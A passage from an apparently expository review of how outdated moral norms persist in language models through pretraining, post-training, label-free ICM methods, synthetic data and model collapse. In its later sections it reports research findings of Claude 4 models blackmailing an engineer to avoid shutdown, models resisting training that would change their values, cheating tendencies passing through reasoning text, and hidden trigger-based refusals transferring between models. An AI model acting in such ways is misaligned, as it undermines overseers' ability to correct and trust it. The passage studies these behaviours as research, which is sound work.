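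In an experiment, 240 people in the US and UK predicted the verdicts of one of the two models. Beforehand, both groups thought that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. For the talkie group, this gap of 0.80 points on a seven-point scale disappeared, while for the GPT-5.5 group it hardly changed. The talkie group was not much more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to report reconsidering their own values. However, they knew that talkie was a historical model. An ordinary assistant's default answers aren't labelled with a date, so its users may not discount an old norm in the same way.

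Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, set an earlier cutoff. Their 7.24-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, was trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from books. On descriptions of 2,344 historical events, its loss rose for events after the cutoff, while the loss of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed fairly flat. So the cutoff limits what the model has learned about events. Most of the corpus dates from the nineteenth century, so if the model's norms follow the same proportions, its default would date from well before 1913.

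That test covers knowledge of events. The same method would work poorly for norms, because the loss depends on wording as well as opinion. Yakura and colleagues calculated talkie's loss on sentences their participants had written. A sentence calling spanking "not a good practice" had a loss of 2.6 per token, although talkie chose the opposite verdict. A sentence calling interracial marriage "bad because of tainted bloodline", an awkward phrase, had a loss of 7.3 per token, although it agreed with talkie's verdict.

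The Polish models reproduced prejudice from their corpus. When Kocur gave them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model continued with a stock figure of antisemitic writing, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest imitated a population study and invented contradictory counts of Jews. Prejudice was much rarer after prompts that named no group. Of 2,577 continuations by the largest model, 320 (12.4%) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. This suggests a rate of about 1% across all continuations, though three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate.

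A low overall rate doesn't help someone who asks about one of those groups, because the model's probabilities depend on the topic. Topics that arose after the cutoff cause a different problem. The largest Polish model, asked when the Berlin Wall fell, gave 1896 and described a building collapse. Similarly, a model might apply to a new social practice whatever its corpus contains about the most similar older one.

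*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison by fine-tuning versions of Llama 3 on books from one decade at a time. The 1950s version portrayed a chief executive as a woman in 8% of answers, and the 2010s version did so in 22%. References to same-sex relationships rose from 2% to 12%. But newer books also brought new prejudices. The share of answers linking Islam with defacing a monument rose from 22% to 48%, with a sharp increase in the 2000s. Because the starting model had already learned from modern text, these figures show how far a period's books can shift a model, not how a model trained only on those books would answer.

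Experiments with artificial cutoffs provide only limited evidence about ordinary models. In a corpus that ends in 1930, almost no text expresses later norms, so the model can learn little besides the old ones. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when old and new norms compete, as they do in the worked example. In particular, they can't show whether a model answers an undated question with a blend of norms from all periods or whether the question's modern phrasing is enough to bring out the recent view.

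The historical models also contain some modern information. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had picked up some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. They also used Anthropic's Claude models to rate answers and supply practice conversations in post-training, and acknowledge that this made the assistant version less true to its period. Any modern norms talkie absorbed would probably make it more like GPT-5.5, so they can't explain why the two disagree, but differences in the models' size, writing style and training method might. Yakura and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, between talkie and a modern twin that Levine and colleagues built with the same design and amount of computation but trained on web text.

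Comparing models with successive training cutoffs, such as ProgressGym's historical models, can show how verdicts change from one period to the next. A test of the worked example would instead compare otherwise identical models trained on different proportions of old and new text.

### Whether limited memory forces one set of values

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that larger models are driven towards a single, consistent set of values. They gave 106 models questions from the World Values Survey and scored the answers on ten basic values, such as power, tradition and benevolence. They compared the results with those of about 95,000 people. The advanced models formed tight clusters at the edge of the human range or beyond it, and the researchers report that the clusters get denser as models get larger. Their explanation has four steps:

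1. A model can store only about 3.64 bits of information per parameter, according to an estimate by other researchers.
2. Its training corpus contains far more information than that.
3. To keep its loss low, the model must therefore discard particular facts and keep general patterns.
4. Those patterns include ways of weighing and judging things, so a very large model has to merge many human perspectives into one consistent outlook.

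The first three steps are plausible. At that rate talkie could store about 47 billion bits, less than a fifth of a bit for each token in its corpus. The fourth step doesn't follow, because a larger model has more memory, so for a given corpus the pressure to discard information is greatest on small models.

Discarding detail also does not produce a consistent outlook. In the worked example, a model without the capacity to learn how the periods differ would approve with probability 0.41 whatever year the prompt named, so it would sometimes accept the practice and sometimes condemn it. A model with more capacity could learn all three rates and get a lower loss. Limited capacity would therefore make a small model harder to steer but would not give it a single view. The limited Polish spelling results are consistent with this, since the models with 107 million and 349 million parameters each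 kept both spellings.

The paper's figures on how widely each model's answers spread don't support the claim either. It reports an average spread of 0.159 for the closed models, which include the largest, and 0.110 for open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. (The twelve closed models it lists average 0.186, which widens the gap.) Comparisons within a model family are fairer, because its models tend to have similar training, but the results are mixed.

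| Family | Spread, smaller model | Spread, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.210 (3 billion parameters) | 0.069 (14 billion) |
| Qwen3 | 0.169 (4 billion) | 0.079 (8 billion) |
| Hunyuan | 0.106 (4 billion) | 0.181 (7 billion) |
| GPT-4o | 0.095 (mini) | 0.116 (full) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.065 (mini) | 0.080 (full) |

These numbers are rough because Zhang and colleagues measured spread on a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, a method that keeps similar points together but distorts distances. A model's spread is also hard to compare with a country's, because it comes from asking one model the same questions in 625 situations, while the country's comes from asking many people once. One person questioned 625 times would presumably also vary less than a nation does.

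Some of the models' values also changed easily, which is evidence against a fixed outlook. A prompt raised one Qwen model's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85, although similar attempts to raise the score for tradition had little effect. Zhang and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of Bloom-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Both versions in each pair had the same number of parameters, but the post-trained version's answers were more tightly clustered. This makes post-training a likelier cause of the narrowing than a shortage of memory.

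## What later training changes and what it keeps

Post-training could weaken the influence of old text by giving a model a newer default answer, or strengthen that influence by removing alternatives the pretrained model could still produce. Experiments have found both effects, sometimes in the same model.

### Which stage sets the default

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models through post-training, two from Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion). They saved copies of each model during this training and asked every copy the same 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration. The questions came from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots, and covered 11 topics, including abortion, the death penalty and family values.

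Each copy answered every question five times in its own words. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. A stance's "drift magnitude" is the change in its probability over a training stage. Its "drift time" is the share of the stage's steps that pass before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest value.

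Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early, in a direction that depended on the dataset. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of the conversations relevant to the topics take no side. Alpaca contains machine-written tasks and answers, and 67% of the relevant ones are supportive. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38 within about the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

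Developers mostly use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they could change a model's default on immigration without intending to. A model with a neutral default may also be refusing to answer rather than discussing the issue even-handedly. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, the model refused in 62% and gave a balanced discussion in 38%.

This seems to conflict with Ceron and colleagues' finding that OLMo's political stances were largely in place before fine-tuning. But they measured a correlation across issues, which wouldn't change if the model's stance on every issue shifted by the same amount. Fine-tuning could therefore change how openly a model favours any cause but keep the order of preference it learned in pretraining.

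Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation with three algorithms, using two popular datasets of about 61,000 comparisons each. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the usual choice for RLHF, trains the model to score higher on a reward model but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) also drops the starting point as a reference, and mostly stops changing the model once it favours the preferred answer by a set margin.

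They report "minimal to no value drift" at this stage, but their figures vary more than this suggests. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on UltraFeedback, one of the datasets.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

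The paper counts the 0.15 shift from fine-tuning on Alpaca as evidence that fine-tuning sets values, and SimPO produced a larger shift on immigration. Preference optimisation usually changed the models' values less than fine-tuning on WildChat did, but it still changed them.

Where the effect was small, a plausible reason is that the preferred and rejected answers in both datasets usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance the value gap. To widen it, they had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They then trained models with either the supporting or the opposing answers marked as preferred.

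When the preferred responses supported immigration, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO didn't change it. When the preferred responses opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way, without making opposition its main stance. The paper concludes that preference optimisation can override the values set by fine-tuning, but on immigration, at least, the evidence is better for amplifying a stance the model already has than for reversing it.

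A difference in learning rates also complicates the comparison between algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for moving away from the starting point, and weakening the penalty did allow larger shifts. But they also ran DPO with a learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, and this could account for part of the difference in results.

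The value gap is the important finding for whether human feedback can correct outdated norms. If both candidate answers describe a family as a married couple with children, raters can only choose the better-written one. Their choice teaches the model nothing about other families, even if the raters themselves hold modern views.

### How one answer crowds out the others

When the two answers do differ on a norm, preference optimisation can have a much stronger effect than pretraining. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the split of opinion in its data, whereas the standard form of RLHF maximises

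E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model during training, π₀ is the model at the start, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A larger β ties the model less tightly to its starting point. The best solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y))

If one answer scores higher than another by Δ, training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(βΔ). In the worked example, the pretrained model approved of the invented practice with probability 0.41. If approval scores 0.1 higher than disapproval, that probability rises to 0.84 with β at 20 and to 0.99 with β at 50. If the raters hold the older view and disapproval scores 0.1 higher, the probability of approval falls to 0.09 or 0.005, respectively. The same procedure can therefore replace an old norm or make it nearly unanimous, depending on the raters.

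In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested what happens to the perspectives that post-training disfavors, and distinguished two effects. In default collapse, a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, explicit instructions to take another perspective become less effective. A model can have default collapse without steerability loss. For example, an assistant may suggest recipes with meat by default but switch once it learns that the user is vegan. Steerability loss is more serious for lock-in, because it leaves users less able to get a different view by asking for one.

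The main experiments used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday choices. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each side of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. In one question, a traveller can either plan every stop beforehand or decide along the way. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of each dimension, for twelve runs per model. They held out 1,536 questions for testing, including all those about work or family.

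Each model first received a neutral prompt, then an instruction to answer according to one side, and then an instruction to answer according to the other. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. The tests also measured recognition, or whether the model could tell which answer expressed a given side. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1.

| Measure on test questions | Before | After one-sided fine-tuning | After added recognition training |
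|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first figure must be 50% because the runs cover both sides of every dimension. Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The results were almost the same for work and family, which the training questions didn't cover, so the models had learned something more general than a list of answers.

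However, multiple-choice tests exaggerate the loss. Dierking and colleagues also had the models answer in their own words and used another model to rate the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 means fully following the instruction and 4 is balanced. When told to take the side that training had opposed, Llama 3.1 averaged 6.28 before fine-tuning and 5.12 after it. It could still argue for that side in prose, even though it almost never picked that side's answer from a list. Its default prose answers also shifted towards the trained side, from 4.00 to 6.09.

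The RLHF experiments are closest to the case of a norm in transition, because some of them simulated raters who disagreed. At the highest β, the model chose the favoured side by default on 92% of questions when the raters were unanimous and on 93% when a quarter of them dissented. Even when the raters split 55 to 45, it did so on 70%. If three-quarters of raters still held an old norm, a model trained this way might show almost no sign of the disagreement.

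But a model can develop a one-sided default without losing much steerability. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, default collapse was nearly complete at every β tested, while steerability stayed above 80% at the lowest β and fell below 25% at the highest. Recognition training also restored steerability in Llama 3.1 without undoing most of the new default. Some of this recovery may have come from practice with similarly worded prompts, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge. The recovery still suggests that the alternatives had become hard to reach rather than disappeared. However, restoring them took further training, which ordinary chatbot users can't do.

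These figures don't measure the difference between a base model and the assistant made from it, because Dierking and colleagues use "base" for whatever model they started from, and GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant. Their fine-tuning also pushed a single value in one direction, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims. When they repeated the fine-tuning with political questions from Pew surveys, steerability fell only from 46% to 31%. For the direct comparison, they cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks.

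### Whether the old norms return

Even a successful change to a model's default may not last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to revert to their pretraining distribution, a tendency they call elasticity. They start from the link between prediction and compression. A program can compress text by giving short codes to the tokens a model predicts are likely, so a model with a lower loss compresses text better.

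Ji and colleagues then treat the whole of training as compressing one pooled collection, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a developer adds a little new data that pulls the model elsewhere. Its fit to the pretraining data and to the alignment data (the examples of desired behaviour) gets worse, but not equally. Under their assumptions, the loss of fit is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

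|D₁| × ΔKL₁ ≈ |D₂| × ΔKL₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment data, and each ΔKL is the change in the mismatch between the model and that dataset. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger, a disturbance worsens the model's fit with the alignment data by roughly 1,000 times as much as it changes the fit with the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

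Pooling the datasets is the doubtful step, because developers train on them one after another, and recent data can have far more influence than their size suggests. If only size mattered, WildChat's roughly 256,000 training examples could hardly have moved a Llama model's stance by 0.38. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

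In the first of two experiments testing the idea, Ji and colleagues saved three successive copies of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers from later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). They interpret this as resistance to alignment. Familiarity could also explain it, since the later copy had already trained on all the data that shaped the earlier one, but not the reverse.

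In the second experiment, the researchers looked for a rebound by fine-tuning Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more training in the first round started out performing better, but their performance fell faster during the second round and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, and Ji and colleagues attribute this to the models being close to their pretraining distribution again. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

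These results show that a small amount of contrary data can undo a larger amount of fine-tuning. They don't show a model drifting back by itself, because the second round of training pushed it in that direction. Ji and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety training, which is closer to an old norm returning during unrelated updates.

The recognition training by Dierking and colleagues was an unplanned test of whether trained defaults last, because it trained the models on a different task after their defaults had changed. In ten of the twelve Llama runs, the default stayed on the trained side for at least 92% of questions. The exceptions were the run trained towards competition over care, which fell to 74%, and the run trained towards the short term, which fell to 35%. Both had been trained against the model's original leaning. Three other runs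 had also been trained against a clear leaning but kept their new defaults, so models seem to have some tendency to return to their original leaning, but they don't always do so. The recognition questions presented both sides as correct in turn, which may have weakened the defaults.

Apart from the effect of dataset size, a norm may also survive because the model acts to stop training from changing its values, as models have done in some experiments.

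### How far a new norm carries

Replacing a norm also requires the new one to hold in situations the training examples didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of this kind at Anthropic. Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly as agents in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats.

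Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on pretraining when their later training gave too little guidance. They suspect that a model treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation depends on gaps in the later training and does not need the pooling argument.

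Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which the AI behaved well, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test did not improve the results of separate, broader audits.

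A dataset about a tenth the size of the first one worked as well as the largest set and did better on those audits. In it, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the model is never trained on the situation in the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. Before training, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

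Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it didn't test whether the benefits would last through training with an unrelated or opposing aim.

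Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of research plans, not the result of one experiment. It is consistent with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious kind of training fixed little beyond the test, and whose successes depended on carefully made data.

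*Teaching Claude Why* suggests that a developer who wants to replace an outdated norm should explain the new norm and the reasons for it in many kinds of text, instead of only correcting bad answers. Lindsey's warning suggests also testing the model in situations far from the training examples. For example, a model might learn to define a family inclusively when asked, but still draft a school form with one box for the mother and one for the father.

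Replacing an old norm may also be harder than preventing blackmail. Most writing about blackmail presumably condemns it already, so training had to teach the model to apply a familiar norm to an unfamiliar situation. Much less text supports a recent norm, and a corpus may contain more arguments against it than for it. Kutasov and colleagues did not test a case like that.

If poor generalisation is the obstacle, AI systems may be able to help find better training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to design fixes for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of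 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could check their fixes against public benchmarks. To correct a model's answer about a norm that society has only begun to question, somebody would first have to notice that the answer is out of date and write a test for it.

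## How a model's norms pass to its successors

Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 of "value-lock", arguing that a model's norms go out of date as the model ages. Their warning depended on the high cost of retraining large models. They cited an estimate that training one BERT model took as much energy as a flight across the United States, and GPT-3 had hundreds of times as many parameters.

Because developers now replace their models so often, norms are locked in only if new models inherit them from earlier ones. Fine-tuning a model costs less than retraining it, but Bender and colleagues pointed out that someone would still have to find text that captures the new way of seeing an issue, and then check that the model had learned it.

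A new model could inherit norms from labels or text produced by an earlier model, from what people write about AI systems, or from the habits of companies and their customers. Researchers have run experiments on all of these except the habits, for which the evidence is mostly reasoning about how organisations behave. None of the experiments followed a dated moral norm from one commercial model to the next.

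### Labels that a model produces

If a model replaces the human raters in preference optimisation, the new model learns whatever norms the judging model applies. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that needs no human labels. ICM starts with a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It then searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best according to the model, and the developer trains the model on those labels.

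The score for a set of labels is

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and P is the probability the model gives to that label after seeing all the others. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when each label is easy to guess from the rest. I counts contradictions, such as rating A better than B and also B better than A. The constant α, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between the two parts. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can give every claim the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

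Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search goes step by step:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the existing ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, accept it with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues.
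5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to claims that already have labels.

A change that costs 5 points has a 61% chance of acceptance when T is 10 but only 0.7% when T is 1. Accepting such changes early helps the search get away from a bad start.

An example from the paper shows where the norms come from. Two of its four claims are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two make the same comparison between cheating on a program's tests and writing correct code. The claims can be labelled without contradiction to favour either lying and cheating or honesty and correct code. The honest labels score higher only because of what the model learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that, in such methods generally, the supervision that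 seems to come from nowhere is already in the pretrained model.

ICM works well on familiar concepts. In tests with Llama 3 models, training on its labels gave 77.0% accuracy at checking maths solutions, compared with 78.1% for correct labels. At judging which answer was more helpful and harmless, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for labels from crowd workers. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. Another Anthropic reward model gave the scores, so the chat and safety results show that training on one model's judgements produced answers that another model rated more highly.

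ICM fails on concepts that aren't "salient", meaning prominent in what the model has already learned. In one test, the better of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM could also miss a very new norm, because if hardly anyone has yet written that a practice is wrong, the model has no salient concept of it as wrong.

### ICM on moral questions

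*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgement in four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One benchmark was a sample of 2,024 everyday judgements from Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels agreed with this benchmark at least 81% of the time for every model, more often than labels from chat versions of the same models.

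Results varied widely on ETHICS, a set of short scenarios grouped by moral theory. The Mistral model's agreement rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

The third benchmark combines 38 statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, and checks whether a model affirms each right for each group. Base models failed in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. This test suits ICM unusually well because the correct answer to a given statement is the same for every group, which gives an advantage to a method that searches for predictable labels. ICM's gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Opinion on the last two has changed a good deal in recent decades, so this is roughly what one would expect if ICM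 spreads settled norms more easily than unsettled ones.

Alizadeh and colleagues also built a chain of models that resembles inheritance. ICM labelled 4,000 examples, and a first reward model learned from those and labelled the rest of the roughly 199,000 examples. A final reward model then learned from the whole set. The final model's accuracy on Norm Bank was between 71% and 75%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. An error in the first 4,000 labels could spread unnoticed to all the others.

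These benchmarks can't show whether ICM would find a better norm than the common one. Norm Bank was released as a record of crowd workers' judgements. ETHICS used annotators from the US, Canada and the UK and discarded scenarios on which they disagreed, which removes most questions on which norms are changing. If ICM had produced a sound moral view that most annotators rejected, the benchmark would have counted it as a mistake. A model that kept up with later changes in opinion would also score lower.

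### Whether a new or minority norm could win

ICM's formula scores labels by how well they predict one another and doesn't directly reward popularity, so a minority view can score as well as the majority view. In the worked example, 41% of the corpus expresses approval of the invented practice. Suppose one set of labels for ten related questions consistently marks approval and another consistently marks disapproval. If the model predicts the tenth label with 95% probability after seeing the other nine from either set, both sets score 50 × 10 × log 0.95, or about −26, even though most of the corpus expresses disapproval.

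But a recent norm usually appears in less text, so there are fewer examples of how it applies to particular cases. If the model assigns the tenth approving label a probability of only 80%, the approving set scores −112. The gap widens with every question added. The search also favours the majority, because mixed labels give little guidance and the most probable next label then tends to be the more common one.

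A developer probably couldn't help the new norm by supplying the first eight labels, because the search could later change them. When Wen and colleagues started one search with labels that were all wrong, accuracy fell only moderately because the search later corrected them.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran the search separately for named groups, such as people in a particular country, and put the resulting labels into a prompt as examples of that group's views. Given these examples, a Llama model chose the country's most common answer to survey questions from 13 countries 71.7% of the time, about as often as it did with real survey answers as examples (71.2%). So the search can select a view that is rare in the corpus if somebody names the people who hold it. It can't do this for a minority within a country, because the most common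 national answer always counts as correct.

The search was least accurate for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. Mahbub and colleagues then fixed four answers per country to the true ones, choosing questions on which the model was least certain, and searched again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than thirty points to 70%, compared with only 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. They attribute the weak starting results to sparse pretraining data, which is plausible for Nigeria but odd for Britain, whose people have written so much English text. Because they chose the three worst results for a second attempt, some improvement was also likely by chance. Still, the experiment suggests that a little human input can improve accuracy a lot if the search isn't allowed to overwrite it.

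Qiu and colleagues give a more hopeful argument. They say that people came to see slavery as immoral by noticing that it conflicted with the principle that all humans have innate rights. A search for coherence over enough questions might expose bad norms in the same way. But a conflict can be resolved from either side, and defenders of slavery often kept the principle and denied that it covered enslaved people. ICM would settle on whichever resolution made the labels easier to predict, which depends heavily on the pretraining text. In a corpus from a slaveholding society, that could well be the defenders' resolution.

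The search may also find a different concept from the one the developer asked for. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested several label-free methods, including a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, on political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked which statements were true, the labels from nearly every method followed political leaning more closely than truth. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements as on maths. Similarly, a developer who asked for "acceptable" behaviour could get labels for what one political side tends to say, and might not notice without human labels to compare them with.

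### Text that an earlier model wrote

Developers also train new models on synthetic data. They commonly have an existing model solve problems with checkable answers, then add the correct solutions to the next model's training text. This text seems unlikely to carry moral views, since developers select it for correctness.

A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often said cats, an effect they called subliminal learning.

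Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect in open models and found it fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons, though the best size differed by animal, and it vanished when the researchers trained all of the student's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. Afterward, it mentioned them in 97.9% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, and in 0.9% with a different one. A developer building a new model trains all its parameters, so number lists are probably a poor way to pass on norms.

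Later experiments used more realistic material. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained teacher models on opinions, then trained students on the teachers' answers to ordinary tasks, including exam questions and maths word problems. The students saw no opinion questions, yet on average all three shifted towards their teachers' preferences. A habit of choosing certain options in multiple-choice tests does not seem to explain the shift. Students picked up the preferences from answers to the maths problems, which have no options, and from answers to the exam questions, where opinion training had changed the teachers' choices much less than on another set of puzzles.

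*Imprinting* (2026) used an even stricter filter and reports that this kind of training can shift a student's behaviour. The researchers started with 16,364 science and maths questions, kept those that every teacher answered correctly, and trained the students only on correct answers. The teachers differed in how willing they were to accept harmful requests, but the training text contained neither harmful requests nor refusals. Reasoning text may pass on behaviour particularly well. In another experiment, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on tasks and kept only the reasoning from attempts in which it didn't cheat. A second model trained on that reasoning still became more inclined to cheat.

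Some traits pass more easily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teacher models with a hidden tendency to refuse requests containing a certain trigger. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary text acquired little or none of this tendency, because it hadn't appeared in the text. Students also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token could acquire much more of it. By the same reasoning, a general moral outlook may be more likely to pass to a successor than a view on one narrow topic that the synthetic data doesn't cover.

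These results make inheritance through synthetic data plausible and mean that a developer can't rule it out by reading the data. But the experimenters deliberately gave the teacher models strong traits, and they tested the students immediately after training them on the teachers' data. A commercial model goes through much more training after that stage, some of it intended to change these behaviours.

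### What disappears over several generations

Repeated training on synthetic text can also make rare views disappear. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one. In a process they called model collapse, rare content disappeared first, and after enough generations the output became narrow and degraded.

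Views can disappear partly by chance when one model's output is used to train another. Suppose one passage in 1,000 expresses a particular view, and a model that expresses it at the same rate generates a new corpus of 1,000 passages. The probability that none of them expresses the view is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A model trained only on a corpus that lacks the view can't learn it or pass it on. With billions of passages, chance alone would rarely remove a view completely.

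Decoding can do more damage. In the worked example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduced approval of the invented practice from 41% in the model's probabilities to 33% in its text. If developers train the next model only on that text and repeat the process, approval quickly becomes rare. The table compares this with training in which half the passages in each corpus come from the original human text.

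| Approval in the corpus | All text from the previous model | Half original human text |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 41% | 41% |
| First successor | 33% | 37% |
| Second successor | 19% | 33% |
| Third successor | 5% | 30% |

In the mixed corpus, approval eventually settles at about 26%. This illustrates the main reply to the collapse result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models don't collapse if developers add synthetic text to the original human data instead of replacing it. Developers have good reason to keep the human data, so complete collapse is unlikely in practice.

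The reply is less reassuring about norms than about the quality of text. In the example, the original data keep approval from disappearing, but its share still falls by more than a third. The original data also preserve only the views they contain, in their old proportions. A norm that emerged later needs new human writing to reach a successor model, and some of that writing now comes from people who use chatbots, which creates a feedback loop through users.

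### What people write about AI systems

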